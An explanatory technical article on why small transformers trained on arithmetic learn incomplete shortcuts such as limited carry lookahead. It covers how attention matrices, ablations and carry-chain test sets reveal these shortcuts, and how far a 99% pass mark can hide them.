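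Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained a small transformer, with about 180,000 parameters, on 48 of them and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every pair. On chains of the kinds in the training data, accuracy was between 88% and 94% whichever pair was missing. On the missing pair it varied enormously. These are the four cases that Gray studied in detail:

| Missing combination | Accuracy on it |
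|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% |

Across all 49 pairs, accuracy ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. A test of only familiar combinations would not have shown this, although 88–94% accuracy is also well below the pass marks in the adder contests.

Gray attributes the spread to how much the training data reveals about the missing pair. A right shift drops the last binary digit, so 6 and 7 both become 3. Because different inputs give the same output, a model can represent the operation imprecisely and still do well on the chains it sees. The imprecision shows only when the operation appears in a new combination. XOR and OR share many constraints with the familiar chains, which leaves less room for an imprecise representation.

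This account is plausible but incomplete. Gray also tried a simple program that worked out a table for each operation from the training chains and then searched all the pairs. It got 99.8% on right shift followed by XOR, so the training data contained enough information to determine the answer. The transformer failed because training didn't push it to use that information. The lowest scores also tended to come from pairs of closely related operations, such as NAND and NOR, which are hard to tell apart.

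Gray's main finding counts against this view. Gray set out to show that transformers can learn a rule they have never seen, and the strongest evidence comes from rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell's new value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray never showed the model the outcome for one of them. Changing any single cell reverses the outcome, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite outcome. Gray proves that a range of similarity-based methods must fail on the missing pattern.

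The transformer had only indirect evidence about the missing pattern. It predicted several steps in a row, using its own predictions as the input to the next step, so a wrong value for that pattern led to errors in cells that training did check. In 47 of 60 longer runs, the model recovered the missing outcome. With a more complicated rule and 8 of 32 patterns missing, accuracy on the missing patterns was 96.7% with this feedback. It was 63.1% when the model predicted only one step at a time, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The architecture was the same in both cases, but only multi-step training penalised wrong values for the missing patterns.

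The same effect appears, though more weakly, in chains of operations. When Gray had the model name the operations without writing the intermediate results, accuracy on XOR followed by OR fell from 73% to 29%.

### Rare lapses in remembering one bit

Some failures don't follow any rule that researchers have managed to state. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied perhaps the simplest task that needs memory. The model reads a list of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" means the bit is irrelevant, and after "read" the model must give the most recently stored bit. For the sequence "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

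Carrying in addition has the same structure. A column that always sends a carry is a write of 1, one that never does is a write of 0, and one whose digits sum to 9 is an ignore.

The training strings had 256 instructions, about 80% of them ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. On new strings of this kind, the transformers could look perfect. Liu and colleagues also tested them on strings with 98% ignores and with only 10%, both of which can occur in the training data, but very rarely. The last write is more than 100 instructions back for about one read in 60,000 in ordinary strings, but for about a quarter of reads in the strings with 98% ignores.

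The transformers made scattered errors on both kinds of string, at rates that varied between seeds and within the same run. The LSTM, an older type of network that passes a memory from token to token, made no errors in any of its 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data.

Looking back only a fixed distance, like an adder that checks too few columns, would explain only the failures where the last write is far away. The transformers also failed on strings with few ignores, where the last write is usually a step or two back, and they got most of the distant reads right. Liu and colleagues suggest several causes that may act together. For example, attention can spread too thinly over a long string or settle firmly on the wrong write. They call the errors attention glitches, and "lapse" does seem a better word than "shortcut". But the training check misses them, as it misses shortcuts,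 because the inputs that trigger them are rare.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate these errors. Larger models, more data of the same kind and various adjustments to training all helped, in some cases reducing errors by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably removed them. Training on the unusual strings worked far better than anything else, and 6 of 25 models trained that way made no detectable errors. In 2026, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found isolated errors in transformers that check binary sums, and these look much like the errors Liu and colleagues studied.

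### Why training stops at a partial rule

Training reduces the average loss over the training examples, so each type of problem counts in proportion to how often it comes up. In Charton's natural distribution, the 16 primes from 29 to 97 account for 0.4% of the examples. Once a model has learned the common divisors, learning these primes would reduce its average loss very little.

Two sets of experiments support this explanation directly because the researchers changed the frequencies. When Charton replaced 5% of the training data with pairs whose divisors were evenly spread, a base-30 model learned 25 divisors in 30 rounds of training instead of 250. Liu and colleagues got their best results from rare strings. Zarechnev's experience with carry-heavy sums is also consistent with the explanation, but it involved only a few runs.

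Frequency alone doesn't explain which divisors a model learns. Charton's base-10 model learned 25, the right answer for about one pair in 1,000, but never learned 3, the right answer for one pair in 15. In base 997, the model didn't learn even 2, the right answer for 15% of pairs. A base-10 model can recognise a multiple of 25 from its last two digits but has to combine all the digits to recognise a multiple of 3. Training seems to favour rules that are both useful and easy to compute, and a useful rule that is hard to compute may take a very long time to learn.

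A model may also improve without warning. In base 1000, one model's loss stayed flat for 100 rounds before its accuracy on pairs with divisor 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) shows a similar pattern in modular multiplication, where test accuracy plateaus just above 50% before jumping to nearly 100%. Anyone who stopped training during either plateau would have had good reason to think learning was over, but would have kept a model that had learned only a partial rule.

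### Shorter computations that are still exact

A model can skip steps without getting anything wrong. Liu and colleagues had earlier studied finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a state. They showed that a transformer with few layers can reproduce such a machine by doing many of the updates in parallel. These solutions need fewer sequential steps than the machine does, so Liu and colleagues call them shortcuts too, but they give the right state for every sequence up to the length they are built for.

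Carrying shows how this works. Each column sets the outgoing carry to 1, sets it to 0, or passes on the incoming carry. Two neighbouring columns together also do one of these three things. If the left column sets the carry, the pair has the same effect as the left column; otherwise it has the same effect as the right one. So a network can combine eight columns into four pairs, the pairs into two groups of four, and those into one group of eight. That takes three rounds instead of eight, and the result is correct for all possible digits.

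A model that doesn't work through the columns one by one may therefore still use a correct method. A shortcut is harmful when it leaves out information that the answer depends on, as the base-10 model's shortcut leaves out divisibility by 3.

Training may not find an exact short solution even when one exists. For the flip-flop task, a single attention head can do the lookup by attending to the most recent write, and Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do the whole task. Many of the transformers they trained were much larger, but most of them still made mistakes.

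## The case that the attention matrix exposes a shortcut

The inputs on which a shortcut fails may be too rare to appear in a held-out test, but an attention matrix could reveal the shortcut without them. If the correct answer depends on a digit that no head moves to the position where the model needs it, the model will get some sums wrong, and a reader can work out which ones from the matrix. The best-documented example is the one-layer adder that Quirke and Barez analysed.

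### An adder that uses three columns per digit

This is the five-digit adder whose three heads form a staircase in the attention matrix. It was trained on a new batch of problems at every step, for a total of 1.5 or 1.8 million sums (the paper gives both figures). Quirke and Barez made long carry chains more common in training than they would be by chance, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn them.

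Only six of the 18 rows in the model's attention matrix matter. When Quirke and Barez blanked out the model's internal state in the rows before the equals sign, or in the last row, the average loss was 0.07. Blanking out any of the six rows in between raised it to 0.32–1.18. Removing only the attention heads' output in one of those six rows usually made a single answer digit wrong, the one the model was about to write. Each of the six rows can therefore be treated as the calculation of one digit.

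Quirke and Barez then trained a second one-layer adder from a different random start, with a plus sign before each answer, and found the same staircase. For this model, Quirke and Barez list the pair of digits that each head attends to in each row. They also removed each head in each row and measured how many questions went wrong, using a set enriched with rare cases:

| Digit about to be written | Head on the digit's own column | Head on the next column down | Head two columns down |
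|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-thousands | ten-thousands, 72% wrong | thousands, 20% | hundreds, 10% |
| Thousands | thousands, 59% | hundreds, 25% | tens, 15% |
| Hundreds | hundreds, 60% | tens, 27% | units, 12% |
| Tens | tens, 56% | units, 15% | none |
| Units | units, 54% | none | none |

The units column is missing from the row for the thousands digit. That matters when the hundreds and tens columns each sum to 9, because the thousands digit then depends on whether the units produce a carry. With only one layer, information about the units digits can't reach this row through another position in the problem.

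The only other source is the ten-thousands digit of the answer, which the model has just written and which is the token at the row's own position. To work out a carry from that digit, the model would also need the two ten-thousands digits of the problem, and no head attends to those in this row.

So for 00445 + 00555 and 00444 + 00555, the model has the same information when it writes the thousands digit. It has to write the same digit both times, but the correct digits are 1 and 0, so it must get one of the sums wrong. This argument needs no test data. However, the softmax never makes a weight exactly zero, so the argument assumes that the attention weights on the other columns are too small to matter.

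### Running the procedure by hand

Quirke and Barez wrote out the adder's procedure as pseudocode, which shows which of the two sums fails. Write $S_n$ for the sum of the two digits in column $n$, counting from zero at the units, and let a square bracket equal 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The digit written in column $n$ is then

$$A_n = \big(S_n + [S_{n-1} \ge 10] + [S_{n-1} = 9]\,[S_{n-2} \ge 10]\big) \bmod 10$$

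The second term is an ordinary carry from the next column down. The third is a carry that starts two columns down and passes through a column that makes 9. No term reaches any further, so this is a lookahead of two. For 00445 + 00555 the procedure runs as follows:

| Column | Sum | Next column's sum | Sum two columns down | Carry added | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
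| Ten-thousands | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure returns 0 instead of 1000. Four of the five digits are right, and the wrong one depends on a carry from three columns away.

Quirke and Barez tested whether the heads do what the pseudocode describes. On sums with no carries, replacing the output of the first or second head with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08. Doing the same to the third head raised it to 3.7, which is worse than the 2.3 a model would get by giving all ten digits equal probability. (An appendix gives 4.7 and numbers the heads differently, but there too a single head matters.) The feed-forward layer then combines the three heads' outputs. Quirke and Barez suggest, but haven't tested, that it does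 this with a table of 60 entries.

The top two digits are an exception. The ten-thousands digit had a lower loss throughout training than the middle digits, and Quirke and Barez assume that the model has a better method for it, which they haven't worked out. The model may use the leading digit of the answer, which is the carry out of the ten-thousands column. If that column sums to 9, the leading digit is 1 if a carry came in and 0 if not. The leading digit is already the token at the position where the model predicts the next digit, so this information wouldn't have to pass through any attention head, and the attention matrix wouldn't show it.

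### Whether the adder fails as predicted

Quirke and Barez say the adder handles short chains such as 45 + 55 but has high loss on 445 + 555, as expected from the attention matrix. In the later study, Quirke and colleagues put the accuracy of the one-layer design at 99%, and their own one-layer model had an error rate of 1.26%.

That figure fits the matrix well. A lookahead of two at every digit would fail on 1.35% of random five-digit sums, or on 0.9% if the leading digit used one more column, as it may in the retrained model. A lookahead of one would fail on about 17%.

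The comparison also helps with a conflict between the two papers. Quirke and colleagues give 0901 as the one-layer model's answer to 555 + 446, where the correct answer is 1001. The pseudocode gives 0001. If the model got the hundreds digit wrong as well as the thousands digit, it would have a lookahead of one, which is hard to reconcile with 99% accuracy. It also conflicts with the retrained model, where removing the head two columns down made 10% to 15% of the enriched questions go wrong. The example may come from a less accurate model or may be a mistake. The matrix alone couldn't resolve the conflict, because it sets only an upper limit on a model's lookahead, and a model may not use all the information its heads bring in.

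The loss tables in the original paper are less useful. One gives the average loss by type of question:

| Type of question | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No carries | 11111 + 22222 | 0.021 |
| Ordinary carries | 11811 + 22222 | 0.001 |
| A carry into a column that makes 9 | 17811 + 22222 | below 0.001 |

The type that should be hardest has the lowest loss. But that type combines short and long chains, and the chain in the example is only one column long, which a lookahead of two can handle. The table therefore can't show the failure that the text describes. A second table, which gives the loss for each digit, doesn't show it either. Its highest loss is 0.046, for the tens digit, which depends on just one lower column. The evidence comes from the training graphs, where the loss on long chains stays erratic, and from the later error count.

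Quirke and colleagues tried to fix the adder by adding even more long-chain examples, which sped up training but didn't reduce the final loss. They also spelled out the equals sign as the word "equals" to give the model extra positions before its first answer digit. This didn't help either, because a head in a one-layer model can't attend to the results of calculations at earlier positions, so the model can't use the extra positions to work out carries in advance. A second layer makes that possible, although two layers with only two heads each weren't enough.

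The staircase also stays three columns wide when Quirke and Barez train the same design on 10-digit or 15-digit numbers. Longer numbers have more places for a long chain to occur, so a fixed lookahead produces more errors on them.

### Staircases in models that carry and in models that don't

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a staircase both in adders that fail and in adders that make no mistakes, so a staircase by itself isn't a sign of a shortcut. Most of the models in that study produce all three digits of the answer at once and let any position attend to any other.

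The one-layer models form their staircase suddenly during training, and the loss drops at the same time. None of the six runs reached perfect accuracy. Kruthoff looked at the internal vectors for 20,000 sums and found them loosely grouped by whether a column's own digits add up to 10 or more. They were never grouped by whether a carry arrives from the next column, and Kruthoff concludes that these models don't implement carrying.

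All six two-layer models reached perfect accuracy. Their first layer has the same staircase, but their second layer adds to it. In the run that Kruthoff shows in detail, one head brings in the sum for the digit's own column and another brings in the sum for the column to its right. Kruthoff calls the more important second-layer head the decision head. Without it, the models still got digits right when a carry was due, but in sums with no carries, 48% of hundreds digits and 69% of tens digits were exactly one too high.

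Removing the last feed-forward layer had the opposite effect. Digits in sums without carries were still correct 90% to 96% of the time. When a single carry was due, 86% of hundreds digits and 90% of tens digits were exactly one too low. So the second layer's attention determines where a carry is needed, and the feed-forward layer adds it.

The staircase shows that a model lines up the columns, which every addition method has to do. To find out whether the model carries, a researcher also has to check for attention to the lower columns. The layer where this attention occurs can vary. In one of Kruthoff's runs with different training settings, information about the neighbouring column moved in the first layer instead of the second, and the model was still accurate.

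### When the matrix and the score disagree

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* reaches the same diagnosis as Quirke and Barez for another one-layer adder of five-digit numbers. According to the paper, the attention covers only three neighbouring columns, which isn't enough for long carry chains. But the reported accuracy points the other way:

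| Attention heads | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% |
| 2 | 98.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 100% |

With a lookahead of two, a model could get at most 98.65% of random five-digit sums right. Even if these figures count individual digits, the limit would be about 99.8%. The models with three and four heads did better than that on 10,000 random problems, so they must have received some information about the more distant columns, perhaps through weights too faint to stand out in a plot. Their result also conflicts with the finding by Quirke and colleagues that extra heads barely helped a one-layer model. These models are the clearest example in these studies of why a failure shouldn't be inferred from a plot of the matrix without testing the model on the sums in question.

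The paper's evidence on what individual heads do is stronger. It comes from models that multiply a five-digit number by a single digit and write the lowest digit of the answer first. Three subtasks make up this calculation: multiplying a pair of digits, using a carry, and using a carry while also passing one on. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average and measured the loss on problems that depend on each subtask:

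| Head removed | Multiplying | Using a carry | Using a carry and passing one on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| First | 0.315 | **7.846** | 0.784 |
| Second | 0.632 | 0.979 | **6.161** |
| Third | **5.552** | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each head is crucial for one subtask and much less important for the other two. This result is clearer than those from the ablations on Quirke and Barez's adder, which mainly showed that one head handles basic addition.

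The order of the digits matters here too. With three heads, the multiplier got 99.8% of answers right when it wrote the lowest digit first and 89.8% when it wrote the highest first. The attention maps suggest that the lowest-first model does better because its heads also attend to answer digits already written, which contain information about earlier carries. The highest-first model has only three neighbouring digits of the longer number to work from.

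### The missing connections in a failed multiplier

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is much harder, and ordinary training usually fails. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that failed with one that succeeded. Both have two layers with four heads each and were trained on the same 80,800 problems, with every number written lowest digit first.

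Each digit of a product depends on many pairs of input digits. Call the digits of the two numbers $a_i$ and $b_j$, counting from zero at the units. For position $k$ of the product, the model has to add up all the pairs whose positions sum to $k$, and then add the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the position before:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

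The last digit of the running total $\hat{c}_k$ is the answer digit $c_k$, and the rest is the next carry. For example, in 2314 × 1203 = 2,783,742, the units give 4 × 3 = 12, so the model should write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 1 × 3 + 4 × 0 + 1 = 4, with no carry. The hundreds give 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 17, so the digit is 7. The hundreds digit depends on three products and a possible carry, and the thousands digit depends on four products.

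The model with ordinary training got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. A trainer who looked only at per-digit accuracy might think it was nearly finished. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest first, then the third-lowest, but never learned the four in the middle. Its scores didn't improve even after 60 passes through the data, and a 12-layer model did no better.

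The successful model first trained on examples that included the worked steps of the multiplication. Bai and colleagues then removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the model got every test problem right without writing any steps.

The model's attention matrices show how the input digits reach the answer. In the first layer, each head attends to just one digit from each number and leaves the result at the position where it operates. In the second layer, the heads collect these results from several positions. When the model writes the hundreds digit, for example, the second layer attends to the position of $b_2$, among others. There, one first-layer head has already attended to $a_1$ and $b_1$, and another to $a_0$ and $b_2$, which are two of the three pairs the digit needs. Other positions supply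 the third pair and the pairs that determine the carry. Bai and colleagues call this branching pattern an attention tree, and similar trees exist for all eight answer digits.

The failed model has no such tree, and a more direct test confirms that it lacks the connections. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the model's scores for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 problems for each combination. In the successful model, answer digits responded to the input digits they depend on, but in the failed model, the middle answer digits didn't respond properly to the earlier input digits. They also tried to recover the running total $\hat{c}_k$ from the internal vectors, which worked much better in the successful model.

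They then used this diagnosis to repair the failed design. During training, they added a second loss that penalised the model if two heads in its second layer didn't encode the running total at each answer digit. The two-layer model reached 99% without any worked steps. Its attention matrices showed a similar tree, but the model also had a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. A model can therefore get the right information in more than one way, so the absence of one particular tree doesn't prove that it must fail.

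The repair is the best evidence that the missing connections mattered, because a change aimed at them also fixed the answers. But the model's 1% accuracy had already shown that it was failing, so the attention matrix helped to explain a known failure rather than reveal a hidden one. Bai and colleagues also knew what to look for because they had a working model to compare with the failing one.

Ordinary training doesn't always fail at this task, either. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, put a space between neighbouring digits and got 89% of whole answers right with no worked steps or extra loss, compared with 1% without the spaces. The other two runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. Their model has six layers and was trained on a million problems chosen to include many carries. They suggest that the spaces may help by giving the model positions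 used only to predict the next digit. Without the spaces, the model again failed to learn the middle digits.

Satariyan and colleagues found the carries by copying internal states between problems, without interpreting the attention heads. For the thousands digit in their best model, replacing the state at a single space after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to match the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. This locates the carry but doesn't identify the heads that move it there.

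### Failures that the other weights reveal

An attention matrix shows where information comes from, but some shortcuts depend on what the model does with that information. One informal experiment used small transformers with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence was a random block of six letters repeated four times, so a model could predict every letter after the first six by copying.

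The experimenter examined the weights and found that the models lowered the score of whichever letter had just appeared. This usually helps, because a random letter follows itself only one time in 26. But it should make predictions worse on blocks such as AABBCC, which are valid but occur only about once in 17,600 blocks. Tests confirmed this, with the loss rising from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer one.

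The attention matrix alone couldn't have revealed this habit. Part of the habit came from weights that connect the current letter to the prediction without using attention. Some heads also contributed by attending to recent letters and lowering those letters' scores, but a head that copied the letters instead could have had the same attention matrix.

The experimenter then gave the same two models a sequence of two different six-letter blocks, which never occurred in training. The one-layer model favoured repeating the second block, while the two-layer model strongly favoured returning to the first. The experimenter had predicted this difference from the weights. The models' losses on ordinary sequences were similar and did not reveal it.

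### No example of plain memorisation

In all these cases, the failing model either applied an incomplete rule or had never learned to combine the digits it needed. None of the attention matrices exposed a model that had only stored its training answers. Researchers have little reason to look for such memorisation in the matrix, because a held-out test already catches it.

A model that looks up stored answers to whole problems would be hard to recognise from its attention matrix. It needs every digit of the problem to find the answer, so its heads might cover all the columns, just as they would in a model that adds correctly. Gaps in the matrix can show that a model ignores something it needs, but a matrix without gaps is consistent with either a correct method or a lookup table.

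### How to inspect a model

These studies suggest the following procedure for checking a small arithmetic model:

1. List the input digits that each answer digit depends on. For an adder that writes the highest digit first, this means the digit's own column and every column below it.

2. Record the attention weights in the rows where the model writes its answer. Do this separately for different kinds of problem, as Kruthoff did for five patterns of carrying, because an average over random sums consists mostly of easy cases.

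3. Combine the heads in each row and note which digits they cover. If the model has more than one layer, trace each later head back to the positions it attends to, and list what the earlier heads brought there. Include any answer digits already written, along with the token at the row's own position.

4. Compare the two lists. If a necessary digit is missing, find two problems that differ only in that digit and have different correct answers. For a lookahead of two, 00445 + 00555 and 00444 + 00555 will do.

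5. Predict the exact wrong answer before running the model. An answer of 0 to the first sum would support a lookahead of two, whereas 900 would point to a lookahead of one. If the model gets both sums right, the information is reaching it by a route that the matrix didn't show.

6. Change one input digit at a time and measure the effect on each answer digit's scores, as Bai and colleagues did. This picks up influences that are too weak to see in an attention plot.

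7. Remove heads one at a time and then in groups, and record which kinds of problem go wrong. Quirke and colleagues found that some heads look unimportant individually because others do the same job.

8. Keep only the parts that seem to matter and replace everything else with averages. In one five-digit adder, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 parts and retained 94% of the original accuracy, while a random selection of the same size retained none.

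9. Retrain the model with a change that should supply the missing information, such as a second layer or an extra loss. If the failures disappear when the missing connection appears, the diagnosis is probably right.

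## How many failures a passing score can hide

An adder with a fixed lookahead fails on a class of sums that can be described exactly, so a short calculation gives its score on random problems. The result shows which failures a 99% pass mark can rule out.

### The error rate for a fixed lookahead

If we add two random *n*-digit numbers and allow leading zeros, every digit is equally likely. The two digits in each column then produce a carry by themselves with probability 0.45 and sum to 9 with probability 0.10, independently of the other columns.

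Suppose an adder has a lookahead of *w* and assumes no carry when each of the *w* columns it checks sums to 9. It gets a sum wrong if some column produces a carry and each of the next *w* columns to the left sums to 9. The carry passes through those columns to the digit beyond them, but the adder leaves it out because it hasn't checked the column that produced it.

For a given starting column, the probability of this pattern is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 and so on, with one factor of 0.1 for each nine. The starting column must have *w* columns to its left, so it can be any of the lowest *n* − *w*. Adding up over those columns gives

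$$\text{error} \approx (n-w)\times 0.45\times 10^{-w}$$

For three-digit sums and a lookahead of two, this comes to 0.45%, which matches the 4,500 failures in a million counted earlier.

The formula gives the average number of such patterns per sum, which is higher than the share of wrong answers when some sums contain the pattern more than once. Each pattern takes up *w* + 1 columns, so the formula gives the exact error rate when *n* is less than 2(*w* + 1). For ten-digit sums and a lookahead of one, it gives an error rate of 40.5%, while the true rate is 35.1%.

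The exact figure comes from building up the sum one column at a time. Let $P_k$ be the probability that *k* columns don't contain the pattern. It is 1 when *k* is at most *w*, and after that

$$P_k = P_{k-1} - 0.45\times 10^{-w}\,P_{k-w-1}$$

The subtracted term is the chance that the new column completes a pattern and the columns below that pattern contain no other. Patterns can't overlap, because each starts with a column that produces a carry and continues with nines. With a lookahead of one, $P_2$ is 0.955, $P_3$ is 0.91, and $P_{10}$ is 0.649.

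For the one-layer adder, the formula gives a failure rate of 1.35%, while Quirke and colleagues measured 1.26%. Over a million questions, that is a difference of 879 failures, and chance would typically shift the count by only about 115. The difference may arise because the model uses extra information for its top digits, or because the test questions were not uniformly random.

### What the contest rule lets through

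Paradigm's rule requires 9,900 correct answers on 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, so it allows 110 mistakes. For ten-digit numbers, the calculation gives:

| Lookahead | Accuracy on random sums | Expected errors in 10,000 | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 3,514 | certain |
| 2 | 96.4% | 357 | certain |
| 3 | 99.7% | 31 | almost certain |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2.7 | 93% |
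| 5 | 99.998% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 6 | 99.9998% | 0.02 | 1.8% |

An adder with a lookahead of two would fail the contest, but one with a lookahead of three would pass comfortably, making only about 41 mistakes even if it got all ten edge cases wrong. An adder with a lookahead of six would probably make no mistakes on the random part of the test, so it could fail every edge case and still score 99.9%.

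The rule can pass a model with a limited lookahead, but that doesn't show that any listed entry has one. Papailiopoulos uses the same mix of ten edge cases and 10,000 random pairs, and the trained entries he lists score between 99.03% and 100%. One scores 99.69% and another 99.97%, close to the figures for lookaheads of three and four. But the score only counts mistakes, so 31 mistakes of another kind would also give 99.69%. Models that write the lowest digit first can also work out each carry from the digits already written, so they need a lookahead less.

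A perfect score is much stronger evidence than one of 99.9%. Papailiopoulos's edge cases include carry chains of the maximum length, which an adder with a lookahead of six would get wrong. Zarechnev's MicroAdder, trained on carry-heavy sums, got all 10,010 problems right, so a fixed lookahead of that kind can't explain its score.

Larger random tests can still miss an incomplete lookahead. The ten-digit adder that Quirke and colleagues trained made no mistakes in a million questions, which rules out a lookahead of five, since that would cause about 22 mistakes. A lookahead of six would cause about two and has a 17% chance of causing none, and a lookahead of seven would most likely go unnoticed. The same test is decisive for their five-digit adders that made no mistakes, because the longest incomplete lookahead for five digits is four, which would cause about 45 mistakes.

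### Scores sorted by carry chain

A tester can instead sort the problems by what the carry has to do and report a score for each group. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, did this to test whether language models look only one column ahead. They wrote five sets of 100 three-digit sums and examined the first digit of each answer:

| Example | Sum of the tens digits | Carry into the hundreds | Enough to check the tens? |
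|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | no | yes |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | no, the carry stops at the tens | yes |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | yes, from the tens | yes |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | yes, from the units | no |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | no | no |

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, each with about seven billion parameters, did well on the first three kinds but poorly on the last two. The last kind is easy to forget because it involves no carrying, but without it, an adder that always applied a carry after a nine would get a perfect score.

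The sorted results support the one-column explanation better than the overall scores do. Baeumel and colleagues predicted that a model with a lookahead of one, guessing at random when the tens sum to 9, would get 97.4% of first digits right. That figure assumes all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, are equally likely, but with random digits a sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so the prediction should be about 95%. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. Three of the four scores beat the corrected prediction, so the models seem to handle some of the sums of 9 correctly without guessing.

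Sorting can also reveal unexpected weaknesses. The one-layer, four-digit adder that melephant published did worst on carry chains (89.45%), but it also did worse on sums with no carries (95.70%) than on sums with a single carry (99.22%). A similar model, described in *Fixed-width addition transformer*, got 99.32% of answers right overall, enough for a 99% pass mark, but only 97.27% on carry chains and on sums with no carries.

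One possible reason is that nines are more common in sums without carries. If no column reaches 10, each column has an 18% chance of summing to 9, compared with 10% in ordinary random sums. For each nine, the model has to detect that no carry is coming. This explanation would fit the trouble Mistral and Gemma had with sums like 256 + 142, but nobody has tested it on these two adders.

Each group probably has only 256 problems, because all the scores by type for both adders are whole multiples of 1/256. A score of 97.27% would then mean seven mistakes. An adder with a true error rate of 0.3% would make no mistakes on a group of that size almost half the time.

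The sorting also has to use the right property. Quirke and colleagues rank addition questions by how many columns a carry passes through, and put the hardest class of five-digit sums at about 2% of questions. Their example is 11111 + 88889, where a carry starts in the units and passes through four columns that each sum to nine. But 2% is the chance that all five columns produce a carry by themselves, a case that an adder with a lookahead of one handles easily. A chain like the one in the example occurs in only 0.0045% of random sums. For ten-digit sums, they give about 0.03%, but the true figure is one in 2.2 billion. Anyone relying on the 0.03% figure would expect about three of the hardest problems in a random test of 10,000, when there would almost certainly be none.

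Carry-chain scores are useful during training too. MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer* describes a small adder that first learns single carries, then double carries, and so on up to the longest chains in its training range. If a ten-digit adder learns in that order, its score passes 99% once it can look three columns ahead. A trainer who stops there gets an adder that fails on longer chains, which more training might have fixed.

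MathWorks also points out that the distribution of chain lengths depends on the number base. In binary, half of all columns pass a carry along, so a lookahead of three would fail on about 21% of random ten-digit sums, and a random test would expose it immediately. In decimal, the same lookahead fails on 0.3%.

### Edge cases that must all pass

The sum 9,999,999,999 + 1 exposes every incomplete lookahead in a ten-digit adder, because the units produce a carry and the other nine columns all sum to 9. A tester would need about 6.7 billion random sums for a 95% chance of catching a lookahead of nine.

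The largest possible numbers make a much weaker test. In 9,999,999,999 + 9,999,999,999, every column sums to 18 and produces a carry on its own, so a lookahead of one gives the right answer. An edge case chosen for its size may therefore not test carry chains at all.

Testing one long chain isn't enough either. A model might handle a run of 9 + 0 columns but not a mixture of 4 + 5 and 7 + 2, or handle chains that start in the units but not ones that start in the thousands. Ten-digit sums allow 45 combinations of starting column and number of following columns that add up to nine. A tester could write one sum for each combination, plus a second in which the starting column falls just short of producing a carry, as in 445 + 555 and 444 + 555. Requiring all 90 answers to be right would test carrying far more strictly than the contest's 10,000 random pairs, and would take less time to run.

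Both studies that examined the internal workings of addition models used hand-made test questions. Quirke and Barez wrote more than 100, including 123 + 877 and 81818 + 18182, to cover each type of carry at each digit where it can occur. Quirke and colleagues built a validation set of edge cases for their later models. Neither team used these questions in training, where a model could have memorised such a small set.

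The contest's ten edge cases offer less protection. Papailiopoulos publishes the checking program and the seed for the random pairs, so contestants can run the exact test as often as they like. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but someone who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the ten edge cases may end up with one that fails similar ones. Testing each entry on new edge cases, written after the entry is final, would avoid this.

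Even with a fresh test set, you can find only the failures its writer thought of. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found isolated errors in their binary models that mostly differed from one model to the next, so no list of problems with long carries would reliably have included them.

### Longer numbers

If an adder with a lookahead of three could accept 100-digit numbers, it would fail on about 4% of random sums, compared with 0.3% of ten-digit ones. But most small adders break down on longer numbers for other reasons, so the result is hard to interpret.

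In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained models of about 10.6 million parameters, not counting their token vectors, to write out their working. For addition, this meant splitting the numbers into hundreds, tens and ones. One model got 510 of 514 sums right (99.22%) when the numbers had two or three digits, as in training, but none of 486 right when they had four digits.

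The large drop may have little to do with carrying. None of the addition problems in the model's training included a number with more than three digits. Kasliwal also used a standard tokeniser, which often turns a two- or three-digit number into a single token but splits four-digit numbers irregularly, and acknowledges that this could account for some of the drop. The test clearly shows that the model can't add four-digit numbers, but not whether its method for three-digit numbers was a shortcut.
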